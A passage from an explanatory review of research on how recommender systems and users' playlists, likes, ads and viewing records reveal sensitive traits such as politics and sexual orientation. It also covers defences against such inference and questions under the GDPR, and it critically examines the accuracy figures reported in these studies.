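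Most of their results were modest. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of people assigned to a group who really belong there with the share of the group's members the program finds. Averaged across groups in proportion to their size, the scores were 0.71 for gender (0.54 for random guessing), 0.64 for employment (0.48) and 0.63 for being in a relationship (0.50). Predictions of smoking barely beat guessing, at 0.72 against 0.71, and predictions of living alone didn't beat it. Only 14% of the participants lived alone, and the programs couldn't pick them out from their playlists.

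Age, employment and being in a relationship were mainly associated with facts about the playlists themselves, such as how many songs they held and when the owner had added them, rather than with musical taste. Someone who has used Spotify for a decade has older dates in her playlists, whatever she listens to.

*From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the first one, tested more powerful methods on the same 739 people. It dropped the question about living alone, which left 15 characteristics. Its tool, musicPIIrate, builds a network of playlists, linking any two that share a song, even if they belong to different people. The tool adjusts the description of each playlist using those of its neighbours, combines all of a person's playlists into one vector, and predicts the trait from that. The earlier programs made a prediction from each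 playlist separately and averaged the results.

The new tool predicted 9 of the 15 characteristics more accurately than the simpler programs did. The gains were often small, such as 0.59 against 0.58 for drinking alcohol and 0.44 against 0.39 for neuroticism. The simpler program was clearly better on openness, at 0.35 against 0.25.

These scores also use F1, but they give every group equal weight, however small. A program that always answers "non-smoker" would be right about 80% of the people in this sample but would score only 0.44, because it never finds a smoker. The "random classifier" that Cecconello and colleagues use for comparison has exactly this score for smoking, and its other scores also match a program that gives everyone the same answer. It scores 0.12 for neuroticism, which almost any method would beat. A fairer comparison is a guesser who picks each possible answer equally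 often. The third column below gives that guesser's score, calculated from the share of participants in each group.

| Characteristic | Possible answers | Even guess | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Drinks alcohol | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Pays for Spotify Premium | 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Neuroticism | 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
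| Openness | 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Does sport | 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Country | 10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The programs do better than this guesser on every line, so public playlists do contain some information about their owners. The results give much weaker support to Cecconello and colleagues' claim that the threat is "alarmingly accurate". For sport, the best program barely beats the guesser. Smoking looks like the best result here, but it was one of the weakest in 2024 on the same people with a different version of the score, so it may not be reliable. The survey didn't ask about sexual orientation, political preference or mental health, which Cecconello and colleagues also list among the things an attacker might want to learn.

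### Hiding a trait by adding false choices

The film researchers and the playlist researchers both tried to prevent such predictions by adding choices that the person had never made. BlurMe adds ratings typical of the other gender to each user's history. Strucks and colleagues report that adding 10% more ratings reduced the original gender classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 2.5% while barely worsening the recommendations.

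An accuracy of 2.5% is a poor result for privacy. The question has only two possible answers, so anyone who knows about the padding can reverse the classifier's answers and be right 97.5% of the time. The padding is also easy to notice, because the method kept choosing the same few strongly gendered films. One of them, *Persuasion*, ended up with about ten times its original number of ratings.

Strucks and colleagues changed the method to stop adding a film once its number of ratings has doubled, and to delete some ratings from people who have rated at least 200 films. Accuracy then fell to 19%. Reversing the classifier's answers would still give 81%, but an attacker would find it harder to tell that anyone had altered the data. They also found that BlurMe's padding worked far less well against a classifier trained on rescaled ratings, whose accuracy fell only from 81% to 70%. That is slightly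 worse than always answering "man", but far above 2.5%.

The defence for playlists, JamShield, would have Spotify add a few decoys whenever an outsider requests someone's public playlists. Cecconello and colleagues took the decoys from other users' real playlists, choosing those that misled the attacker's program the most. One decoy per person lowered the program's F1 score by an average of 10%, and up to four lowered it further for some traits. Blurring or removing Spotify's audio measures made almost no difference.

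JamShield's test assumed that the defender has a copy of the attacker's program and knows each user's true trait. The defender needs both to choose a misleading playlist, so a service using this method would have to hold the information it was trying to protect. The method would also protect people only from outsiders, since Spotify itself would know which playlists were real.

### Listening, viewing and browsing logs

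Much less has been published on purely implicit records. The main study of listening, *Just the Way You Are* (Anderson, Gil and colleagues, 2021), used private Spotify logs from 5,808 users over three months. The logs contained 17.6 million songs and more than 662,000 hours of music, or about 3,000 songs and 114 hours per person, compared with 68 Likes for the median Facebook volunteer.

The researchers summarised each person's record in 211 measures and used them to predict scores on the five standard personality traits. They describe the accuracy as "moderate to high" and argue that it contradicts an earlier meta-analysis of self-reported musical taste, which found that personality plays only a small part in musical preference.

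The 211 measures included demographic information as well as moods, genres and listening habits, so the result doesn't show how well listening alone predicts personality. Personality varies somewhat with age and gender, and a program given these facts can use them directly. In a meta-analysis of social media data by Azucar and colleagues, adding demographic information improved predictions of agreeableness and neuroticism. A clean test would compare predictions from demographic facts alone with predictions from those facts plus the listening log. Matz and colleagues did this for income and found that Likes and posts explained a further 6–16% of the variation.

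More recently, Goyal, Hanji and colleagues (2025) used logs from the music site Last.fm and found that extraverts tend to prefer energetic genres such as hip-hop and techno. This is an average difference between groups. Men are taller than women on average, but guessing a person's sex from height alone would produce many mistakes, and extraverts and introverts may overlap far more in their musical taste than men and women do in height.

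Roy and colleagues briefly describe a study that identified private information from people's viewing histories on online video services. They also describe one by Salamatian and colleagues that inferred political views from the television programmes, political and other, that people had watched and rated. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* mentions a study that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people.

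Bi and colleagues trained models on Facebook Likes and applied them to people's search queries, which is the closest thing to a test of whether results from Likes carry over to other records. Roy and colleagues report that the models were up to 80% accurate for traits such as age, gender, and political and religious views. This figure is hard to interpret without the base rates. In the Facebook sample, for example, guessing "Christian" for everyone in the religion test would have been right about 90% of the time. Search queries are also words that people type, so they can reveal a religion or an illness much more directly than a choice of film can.

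Records of deliberate choices predict gender and ethnic origin well, and political party, religion and male sexual orientation fairly well. They predict personality, intelligence and income moderately, and life satisfaction and parental separation only barely. Published tests of choices that a service merely logs deal mostly with demographic facts and personality. The listening and browsing studies above did not test sexual orientation, religion or health. A video service could test whether its own data predict these traits if enough users had stated them, but it would not have to publish the results.

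### Why a good score can still mislabel most of the people it flags

Suppose 5% of people have a trait, and a test is right 80% of the time both for those who have it and for those who don't. Among 10,000 people, it correctly flags 400 of the 500 who have the trait and wrongly flags 1,900 of the 9,500 who don't. Only about 17% of the 2,300 people it flags have the trait.

In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, and $t$ is the share of people without it whom the test correctly leaves alone, then

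$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-t)(1-b)}$$

Here the share of flags that are correct is $0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19)$. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because they come from a group 19 times as large.

The example is close to the Facebook result for gay men. If the model's scores for gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a test that is right about 80% of the time in both groups. With a base rate of 4.3%, about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay. That is roughly three and a half times the base rate, but about six out of every seven flags would be wrong.

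A stricter cutoff makes the flags more reliable but misses more people. Under the same assumption about bell curves, a cutoff that wrongly flags only 1% of straight men would find about a quarter of the gay men, and roughly half of the men it flagged would be gay. The choice of cutoff depends on how much harm a mistake would do to the people involved. An advertiser loses little by showing a concert advertisement to the wrong person. Kosinski and colleagues warn that in other settings such a prediction, even if incorrect, could threaten someone's freedom or life.

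A test that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still be used to estimate accurately how common a trait is. In the first example, the test flagged 23% of the 10,000 people. Given its error rates, if a share $b$ of people has the trait, the test should flag a share $0.8b + 0.2(1-b)$. Setting this equal to 0.23 gives $b = 0.05$. The test's owner could therefore say quite precisely how many users have the trait without being able to identify them with any confidence. This works only if the error rates haven't changed since they were measured.

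### Target and TikTok

Two commercial cases appear in almost every discussion of this subject, and neither comes with a measured accuracy.

The American retailer Target tried to predict from their purchases, a form of implicit feedback, which of its customers were pregnant. Kosinski and colleagues mention the case as an example of a company predicting something its customers hadn't disclosed. They cite *The Power of Habit* (2012) by the journalist Charles Duhigg, who also described the case that year in a *New York Times Magazine* article, *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*. His main source was Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target. Customers gave their due dates in Target's baby shower registry, so Pole could see how purchases changed during pregnancy. He found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain mineral supplements, that together gave a pregnancy score and a rough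 due date. Duhigg did not report how often the score was right.

In the famous part of the story, a father near Minneapolis complained to a Target store that his teenage daughter was getting coupons for baby clothes and cots, and later apologised because she turned out to be pregnant. Duhigg attributed this to an employee who took part in the conversation. He did not name the father or the daughter, and his account does not establish that the pregnancy score, rather than an ordinary mailing, produced the coupons. Target told him that most of what he planned to publish was inaccurate, but did not address the points individually.

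Even if the incident happened exactly as described, it is one correct prediction, and a household that received the same coupons by mistake would have had no reason to publicize it. Tim Harford made this objection in his 2014 *Financial Times* article *Big data: are we making a big mistake?* According to Duhigg, Target mixed its baby offers with unrelated ones so that pregnant customers wouldn't feel watched. Harford cited the statistician Kaiser Fung's explanation that Target did this because it knew many of the women who received the offers weren't pregnant. Fung's explanation fits the fact that predictions of uncommon traits often produce many false positives, but it is no better documented than Duhigg's.

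In May 2023, Georgia Wells and Byron Tau reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, citing former employees, that for at least a year some TikTok employees had been able to find what they called a list of users who watched gay content. The former employees said that TikTok sorted videos into topics, including LGBT content, and that an internal dashboard showed which users had watched the videos in a topic. Some employees had complained to managers because they feared that someone could leak the list or use it for blackmail. TikTok replied that it did not identify users' sexual orientation from what they watched.

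If the report is right, the list didn't need a trained predictor, because TikTok had labelled the videos and the list grouped viewers by label. Nobody has published a comparison between such a list and the actual orientation of the people on it, so its accuracy is unknown. It would include straight viewers who enjoy the videos and omit gay viewers who watch other things. Being on the list might expose someone to blackmail even if it was wrong about them.

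## Does a recommender learn sensitive traits when nobody asks it to?

The tests described so far could not show whether a recommender's own vectors already contain a trait. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies keep the vectors private. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) instead collected the suggestions X showed volunteers, worked out which vectors would have produced them, and looked for users' political positions in those vectors.

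### Rebuilding X's vectors

The researchers recruited people in France through newspapers, radio and Twitter advertisements, and offered each of them an analysis of their own feed instead of money. Between January 2023 and May 2024, a browser plug-in recorded the accounts that 682 volunteers saw under "Who to follow", gathering 2.5 million suggestions that covered about 105,000 accounts. The researchers kept the accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers and added the volunteers themselves, for a total of 26,509 accounts.

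X had already published the general design of its system. Each account has a vector of 256 numbers, and the score for suggesting account $t$ to user $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = (z_s + r)^T z_t$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the vectors of the two accounts. The vector $r$ is the same for everyone and represents the type of link, either "follows" or "receives as a suggestion". X had not published the vectors, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti started from random numbers and adjusted them until real links scored high and invented links scored low. They used 110,164 suggestion links and 4,441,670 follow links, with three invented links for every real one.

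To test whether their reconstruction resembled X's system, the researchers held back 10% of the links. The reconstruction scored an actual X suggestion above a friend of a friend that X had not suggested about 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.700). Simple rules, such as suggesting the most-followed friends of friends, did worse than chance. The reconstruction therefore captures part of X's behaviour but misses a good deal.

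The researchers took the users' left-right political scores from an existing data set that places French users according to which members of parliament they follow. Its model estimates each person's position on the assumption that people tend to follow politicians whose views are close to their own. Expert ratings of the political parties set the scale, with the leftmost party at 0 and the rightmost at 10.

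Finally, the researchers looked for a direction in the vectors that matched these scores. A direction is a list of 256 weights, and its inner product with a user's vector is a single number. They chose the weights that made this number correlate most strongly with the left-right score, then did the same for other traits. The table also gives the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in the trait that the correlation accounts for.

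| Trait | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right position | 0.887 | 79% |
| Hostility to elites and institutions | 0.863 | 74% |
| Interest in news | 0.848 | 72% |
| Popularity (number of followers) | 0.730 | 53% |
| Age | 0.562 | 32% |
| Gender | 0.384 | 15% |

The left-right direction isn't just a proxy for age or gender. Among these users, the left-right score correlates only weakly with age (0.13) and gender (−0.08), and the three directions are far from parallel. The true correlations are probably stronger, though, because a program guessed age and gender from each person's profile picture, name and description, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation.

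### How far to trust the 0.887

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used their held-back data to test predicted suggestions, but they did not test the left-right direction on held-back people. The 0.887 correlation therefore describes the same 8,249 users whose scores determined the direction. Fitting 256 weights will produce some correlation even if there is nothing to find. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the scores among the users and refitted the weights 10,000 times. The correlation exceeded about 0.19 only 1% of the time. A textbook correction for fitting 256 weights to 8,249 people gives a correlation of about 0.88 for new people. The correction assumes that users are independent of one another, which isn't quite true in a follow network, but this seems to matter little.

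A bigger problem is that the scores come from follows, which were also most of the data behind the vectors. A person gets a left-wing score for following left-wing members of parliament, and she probably follows other left-wing accounts too. Each suggestion link counted 1.67 times as much as a follow link in training, but there were 40 follow links for every suggestion link. The 0.887 is therefore partly a correlation between two summaries of the same network. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that the follow network largely shaped their reconstruction. A cleaner test would build the vectors from suggestions alone, but such vectors predicted X's behaviour less well, with an AUC below 0.65.

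The scores also cover only 31% of the accounts, because the data set includes only people who follow at least three members of parliament. To check the rest, the researchers looked at which accounts, words and hashtags were unusually common among users at each end of the direction, and these fitted the expected politics. This is reassuring about the extremes but gives little evidence about the people in the middle.

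The users in the study were also atypical. The median account had 7,987 followers, and up to 30% had the old verification badge, which Twitter mostly gave to public figures, journalists and influential organisations. The volunteers tended to be left-leaning men over 35. When the researchers rebuilt the vectors using only the volunteers over 35, the new vectors accounted for 55% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 85% when they reran the original training.

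The study does show that X's published method, applied to a network of follows and suggestions, produces a left-right scale that nobody asked for. It gives weaker evidence about how strongly X's real vectors encode politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the real system uses the follow network along with other signals, such as likes, so it must be able to learn at least as much. That is plausible. X already had a person's follows, however, and following a politician is a public and deliberate political act, so the result says little about what a service could learn from watching and skipping. (Whether X's feed changes people's opinions is a separate matter, the subject of Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*.)

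### A recommender built in the open

Researchers can avoid guessing at a company's vectors by training their own recommender. Building on Faverjon and Ramaciotti (2023), *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) did this in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, using links that French Twitter users had posted. They picked 40,000 people at random from about 362,000 who followed enough members of parliament to have a left-right score, and collected up to 3,200 of each person's latest tweets. About 23.5 million of these tweets linked to other websites, and the recommender's task was to predict which sites each person would link to.

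The recommender used a form of matrix factorisation in which every number in the user and item vectors must be zero or more. Its only input was a table of how often each person had linked to each site. Vectors with 12 numbers predicted best. The recommender scored 0.35 on a measure of how many of its ten suggestions were correct, compared with about 0.0001 for guessing.

Two of the 12 numbers were related to people's politics. For each number, Faverjon and colleagues calculated how far the average for people at each point on the left-right scale was from everyone's average, in standard deviations. They then averaged these distances over the whole scale. The two numbers scored 0.94 and 0.59. None of the 12 scored above 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender.

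Websites also have vectors, which allowed a second check against an independent classification of French media. Left-wing outlets were 1.77 standard deviations above average on one of the two numbers. "Identitarian" outlets were 1.18 above average on the other, and right-wing outlets were 0.81 above. The recommender therefore learned left and right as two separate interests, whereas the X study found a single scale. This is probably because the recommender's numbers can't be negative, so left and right can't be the positive and negative ends of one number. Subtracting one number from the other would give something close to a single scale.

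This is better evidence than the X study in two respects. The left-right scores came from whom people followed, while the training data came from what they linked to, so nothing in the method forced the two to agree. The study also used the recommender's actual vectors. But the recommender is small and no service uses it, and everyone in the sample was interested enough in politics to follow politicians. Many of the websites are news outlets, so their readers' politics would be easy to detect. Faverjon and colleagues say some agreement between people's politics and the sources they cite was to be expected, and present their contribution as showing how it gets into the vectors.

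### An ideological scale from ratings of notes

Community Notes, the system through which X's users add corrections to posts, has a political scale that its designers did want, though they never told the software what the scale should be. Contributors rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. X publishes the code, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name. The predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$ is

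$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ allows for how generous the user is, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note in general. The last term is a matrix factorisation in which each user and each note has a single number. A user gives higher ratings to notes whose number has the same sign as hers.

Suppose $\mu + i_u$ is 0.4 for everyone, and half of all raters have $f_u = 0.5$ while the other half have $f_u = -0.5$. Note A has $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.8$, so the first group gives it 0.9 on average and the second group gives it 0.1. Note B has $i_n = 0.4$ and $f_n = 0$, so both groups give it 0.8. If nine of the ten people who rate note A come from the first group, its average is 0.82, slightly higher than note B's. The model still gives note B the higher $i_n$, because it attributes note A's high average to who rated it. X shows a note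 to everyone only if $i_n$ is high enough, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree.

The Community Notes formula includes no information about politics. It gives each rater one number, chosen to explain as much of the disagreement among raters as possible. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, ran the code for his essay *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023) and reported that the resulting division roughly matched left and right. That was his own interpretation, and he did not compare the numbers with the raters' stated views. If most disputes among raters were about football, the same formula would presumably divide them by their views on football.

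The data in all three cases came from deliberate acts (following an account, posting a link and rating a note). The cases support the idea that a system trained to predict such acts will encode politics when politics explains many of them. None of the cases tests a system that learns only from what people view.

### What a system's outputs give away

If a system's vectors encode a trait, its recommendations may reveal that trait to someone who never sees the vectors. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles* with 435,000 advertisements that Facebook showed to 891 Australian volunteers, who had installed a plug-in that recorded the advertisements and had answered a questionnaire about themselves.

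The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose language model from Google, instead of training a predictor. They asked it to describe each advertisement and then guess the person's traits from all the advertisements in one browsing session. The model gave a short explanation with each guess, then made a final guess about each person from all of that person's explanations. A browser extension that offers coupons or blocks advertisements could collect the same data, because it already has permission to read the page.

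The published comparisons make the results look better than they are. The model identified gender correctly for 74.9% of the volunteers, while a baseline that always guesses the more common gender in the Australian census was right for only 36.5%. The other gender therefore made up about 63.5% of the volunteers, and someone who knew this could have been right for that share without seeing any advertisements. The model did beat that guess, but by about 11 points, compared with 38 over the census baseline.

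| Trait | Possible answers | Always the commonest national answer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 36.5% | 74.9% |
| Age | 7 | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Education | 3 | 21.8% | 44.9% |
| Employment | 3 | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Party preference | 5 | 3.1% | 39.9% |
| Income | 12 | 9.3% | 9.1% |

The party figure has the same problem. The most common answer nationally was right for only 3% of the volunteers, so their politics differed greatly from the country's. The model's 39.9% is twice the 20% expected from random guessing among five answers, but someone who knew how the volunteers were split between the parties would also beat 20%, perhaps by a lot. The age result is more convincing because the model's guesses were off by less than one age bracket on average, compared with about two for the census baseline.

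Facebook asks for people's age and gender when they sign up, and advertisers can choose their audience by both, so an observer who infers these traits from the advertisements a user sees may only be recovering what the user told Facebook. Education and party preference are more interesting, because Facebook's software may have picked up related patterns while learning who responds to what. In 2022 Meta removed advertisers' options for targeting people by political belief, health causes, religion and sexual orientation, but its software still decides which eligible users see each advertisement. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier audits that found this delivery step favours some groups even when the advertiser's settings are neutral.

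Six people also guessed the traits behind 100 of the browsing sessions. They were right about gender 74% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 76% for the newer GPT-5. For party preference they scored 25%, while the six language models tested scored between 25% and 32%. With only 100 sessions, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The language model was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than the human judges. Unlike earlier attacks of this kind, this one didn't need a large set of people with known traits to train on.

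Film recommendations seem to reveal less. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, trained a recommender on MovieLens 1M, the film ratings used in the BlurMe experiments, and had it produce a list of 20 films for each user. They then tried to infer each user's traits from the list. In the easiest case, the attacker also knew the traits of 90% of the other users and the viewing records of 90% of them. The attacker then guessed gender correctly 76.4% of the time, the highest figure in the study, but always guessing "man" would have been right 71.7% of the time.

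| Trait (MovieLens 1M) | Always the commonest answer | Best result from the list alone | Best result with the extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 2 groups | 71.7% | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| Age, 7 groups | 34.7% | 35.0% | 46.5% |
| Occupation, 21 groups | 12.6% | 12.8% | 21.4% |

With only the list and some other users' traits, the attacker did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The list may still contain some information about gender, since it can make "woman" more likely while "man" remains the better guess. Zhang and Liu report accuracy, which misses such partial information; an AUC would show it. The extra data did help, especially for age. The attacker used them to build a copy of the recommender, then used the copy to add 30 similar films to each list and represent every film by a vector.

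Even public recommendations can reveal something about one person. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011), in *"You Might Also Like:" Privacy Risks of Collaborative Filtering*, studied lists of related items, like those online shops show under a product. Suppose an attacker knows several unusual books that a customer has bought. When the customer buys another book, it may soon move up the related lists of those books. One such change means little, because other customers also affect the lists, but a book moving up many lists at once suggests that someone who owns all the known books bought it. The researchers tested this on data from Amazon, LibraryThing, Last.fm and Hunch, a recommendation website.

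They also described an active version against recommenders that copy the choices of a user's $k$ nearest neighbours, the $k$ people with the most similar histories. The attacker creates $k$ fake accounts and gives each one the items they know the target chose. The nearest neighbours of any fake account are then likely to be the other $k-1$ fake accounts and the target. If so, any recommended item that isn't in the fake histories must have come from the target. This attack recovers particular choices, and the attacker would still have to infer any sensitive trait from them.

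### Taking a trait out

Projection is the simplest way to remove a trait from vectors that already exist. Let $w$ be the left-right direction, scaled so that its length is 1. A user's position along it is the inner product $z^T w$, and subtracting that much of $w$ from the vector leaves nothing in that direction:

$$z' = z - (z^T w)\,w$$

The inner product of two accounts' vectors, leaving out the shared vector $r$, splits into a part without $w$ and a part that comes entirely from it:

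$$z_s^T z_t = z_s'^T z_t' + (z_s^T w)(z_t^T w)$$

The last term is positive when the two accounts are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. For example, let $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose a user has the vector $(2, 1)$ and an account X might suggest has the vector $(1, 1)$. Their positions along $w$ are 2.0 and 1.4, so politics contributes 2.8 to a score of 3.0. After projection, the vectors are $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(0.16, -0.12)$, and the score falls to 0.2.

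With 256 numbers per account, other directions can still carry weaker traces of the same trait. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the best remaining left-right direction, removed it too, and repeated this until the strongest remaining correlation was no higher than chance would explain. This removes only information that a weighted sum can pick up. A more complicated predictor might still find traces of the trait, but X can't use them directly because its scores are inner products.

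The researchers then compared 50 suggestions for each user before and after the change. The suggested accounts posted about much the same topics, with a similarity of 0.948 out of 1, and the range of political views among them grew by about half a standard deviation. The paper describes the effect on relevance as marginal, but the changed vectors carried 20.6% less information about which suggestions X had made. Some of that loss is unavoidable because X's own choices partly followed politics, but it is a sizeable change to a recommender. Removing the left-right direction also changed the suggestions more than removing any other trait they tried. It is uncertain whether the wider range of views would do any good, because some research suggests that seeing opposing views can make people more hostile to the other side.

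When Faverjon and colleagues shrank the two political numbers in their recommender, they found the opposite effect. The suggested websites became less varied, because the partisan outlets dropped out and left the mainstream ones that people of all views link to. Accuracy fell by 0.02 for right-leaning users and 0.11 for far-left users. They call these drops marginal too, but 0.11 is large for a recommender whose overall score was 0.35. The results probably differ because one system recommends accounts and the other recommends websites. An account recommender that stops favouring a user's own side can choose from both sides, while a website recommender that does the same is left with the few large mainstream news sites that French readers of all views share.

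Instead of repairing finished vectors, engineers can change the training. In adversarial training, a second program tries to predict the trait from each user's vector while the recommender learns, and the recommender minimises

$$L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{trait}}$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's prediction error, $L_{\text{trait}}$ is the second program's error, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the engineers will give up for privacy. The recommender is rewarded when the trait becomes harder to predict. Because the two programs have opposing goals, the training may never settle. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *RAID* to avoid this by doing without the opposing predictor. It groups users by the trait, finds a distribution of vectors that lies between the groups, and moves every group towards it, while limiting the damage to the recommendations. If women's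 and men's vectors end up with the same distribution, no program can tell from a vector whether the user is a woman or a man.

Users or services can also distort the data before training, as BlurMe does with false ratings and JamShield does with decoy playlists. Zhang and Liu suggest altering the output by replacing some recommended items with others from the same category. This method doesn't require knowing anyone's traits, but it may not hide them well. If romances suggest that a viewer is a woman, replacing one romance with another doesn't remove that clue.

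The other methods all need someone to name the trait in advance and to know it for many users. Projection uses the trait scores to find the direction, the opposing predictor trains on them, and RAID uses them to sort people into groups. BlurMe needs data on which films men and women rate. These methods leave unnamed traits in place. In the X study, the direction for hostility to elites lay at a wide angle to the left-right direction, so removing only the left-right direction would leave most of that hostility in the vectors. Adding random noise to every number doesn't require naming a trait, but it obscures people's tastes along with their politics and makes the recommendations worse.

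### Does unintended encoding count as profiling?

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing data on health or sexual orientation, and personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs and certain other traits, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as interests or behaviour. Recommenders generally fit that definition, since they predict people's interests. The dispute is over whether a recommender that nobody designed to handle politics is also processing political opinions.

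Bouchaud and Ramaciotti distinguish between active and passive profiling. A company profiles its users actively if it sorts them into left and right to sell advertisements, and passively if the sorting is a by-product of predicting whom they will follow. The researchers argue that their method blurs the distinction, because anyone who has the recommender's vectors and a few thousand left-right scores can turn passive profiling into active profiling by fitting a direction.

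Courts have tended to read Article 9 broadly. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice considered data about people's visits to other websites and apps. It held that the prohibition applies to information that reveals a protected trait, even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. On that reasoning, X could not defend itself by saying it never meant to learn anyone's politics.

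The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes a view more favourable to the companies. Its 2021 guidelines on the targeting of social media users say that holding a lot of data from which someone could infer a protected trait does not automatically trigger Article 9. The test is whether the processing leads to such an inference and whether the company has taken steps to prevent it. X's vectors are a difficult case. No employee needs to read a user's politics from them, and X's software never produces a label such as "left-wing". But if the reconstruction is accurate, the left-right component affects which accounts X suggests, so the system uses information about the user's politics that nobody has written down.

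Bouchaud and Ramaciotti see problems whether or not the law covers such vectors. If it does, regulators must say how much political information is too much, and many ordinary AI systems may be illegal. If it doesn't, a platform could fit a left-right direction to its vectors, target people by their position along it, and claim that it holds no political data. A ban that covered only vectors labelled as political would leave a similar gap, since a platform could use another direction that correlates with politics.

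To solve the first problem, regulators would need a threshold based on how well the vectors identify a person's politics or how much they change what she sees. A purely statistical threshold would not solve it. In the X study, which had only 8,249 scored users for 256 weights, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.19. With a million scored users, chance would produce only about 0.016, so a large platform could detect faint traces of almost any trait in its vectors.

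A platform that wanted to check whether its vectors encode users' politics, or to remove that information, would also need political scores for thousands of its users, and those scores count as political data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The French researchers, Faverjon and colleagues, faced the same requirement, so they recorded their processing of political attributes in their institution's GDPR register and obtained approval from its ethics committee.

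## How few choices are enough?

The median volunteer in the Facebook study had 68 Likes, and the Spotify logs held about 3,000 songs per person. Those studies show what a long record reveals, but a service may want to learn about a customer who has just joined. The number of choices it needs depends mainly on how much each one reveals, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate.

### The likelihood ratio

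The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if a person has a given trait, divided by its probability if she doesn't. Suppose 15% of people with the trait watch a typical video when it appears on their screen, and 10% of everyone else do. A watch then has a likelihood ratio of 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. A skip has a ratio of 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.94, so it is evidence against the trait.

These ratios act on odds. The odds of a trait are the probability that she has it divided by the probability that she doesn't, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives

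$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

One watch raises a person's odds from 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) to 1 to 6 (about 14%). If she skips instead, her probability falls from 10% to about 9.5%. For the service to be 90% confident, the odds must reach 9 to 1, which is 81 times the starting odds.

Eleven watches in a row would do it, since 1.5 multiplied by itself eleven times is about 86. But people with the trait skip 85% of these videos, and each skip takes back a little of the gain. Because the ratios multiply, it is easier to add up their logarithms. For someone who has the trait, the average gain per exposure is

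$$0.15 \ln\frac{0.15}{0.10} + 0.85 \ln\frac{0.85}{0.90} \approx 0.0608 - 0.0486 = 0.0122$$

The total needed is $\ln 81 \approx 4.394$, which takes 4.394 / 0.0122, or about 360, exposures. Over that many, a person with the trait watches 54 videos on average and a person without it watches 36. By chance, about a quarter of people with the trait would watch fewer than 50, and the service would still estimate that they probably don't have it.

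The number of exposures needed falls quickly if the videos separate the two groups better. With shares of 30% and 10%, the average gain is $0.3 \ln 3 + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.9) \approx 0.154$, and the service needs about 29.

| Watch it, with the trait | Watch it, without | Ratio for a watch | Ratio for a skip | Average exposures from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.94 | 360 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 6 | 0.97 | 150 |
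| 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 | 29 |

Almost nobody without the trait watches the video in the middle row. Watching it is strong evidence of the trait, but 97% of people with the trait skip it, so on average it is a much worse test than the video in the last row. This is one reason explicitly gay pages contributed so little to the Facebook predictions.

All these figures are too low because the calculation treats each choice as independent of the others. Someone who watches one baking video will probably watch the next, whatever her traits, so the second watch adds less information than the first. If videos came in sets of three and everyone watched all or none of each set, the 360 would become 1,080 and the 29 would become 87. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) make the same point about film ratings in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. The audiences of different films overlap, so one cannot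 multiply the information from one film by the number of films.

Even so, exposures accumulate quickly on a short-video service. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a study in which the median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day. At that rate, 360 exposures take four days and 29 take about a third of a day. A determined viewer goes much faster. Documents in a state lawsuit against TikTok give a figure of 260 videos in under 35 minutes, according to Michigan Public (2024), and at that pace 360 exposures take less than 50 minutes.

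### Choosing the questions

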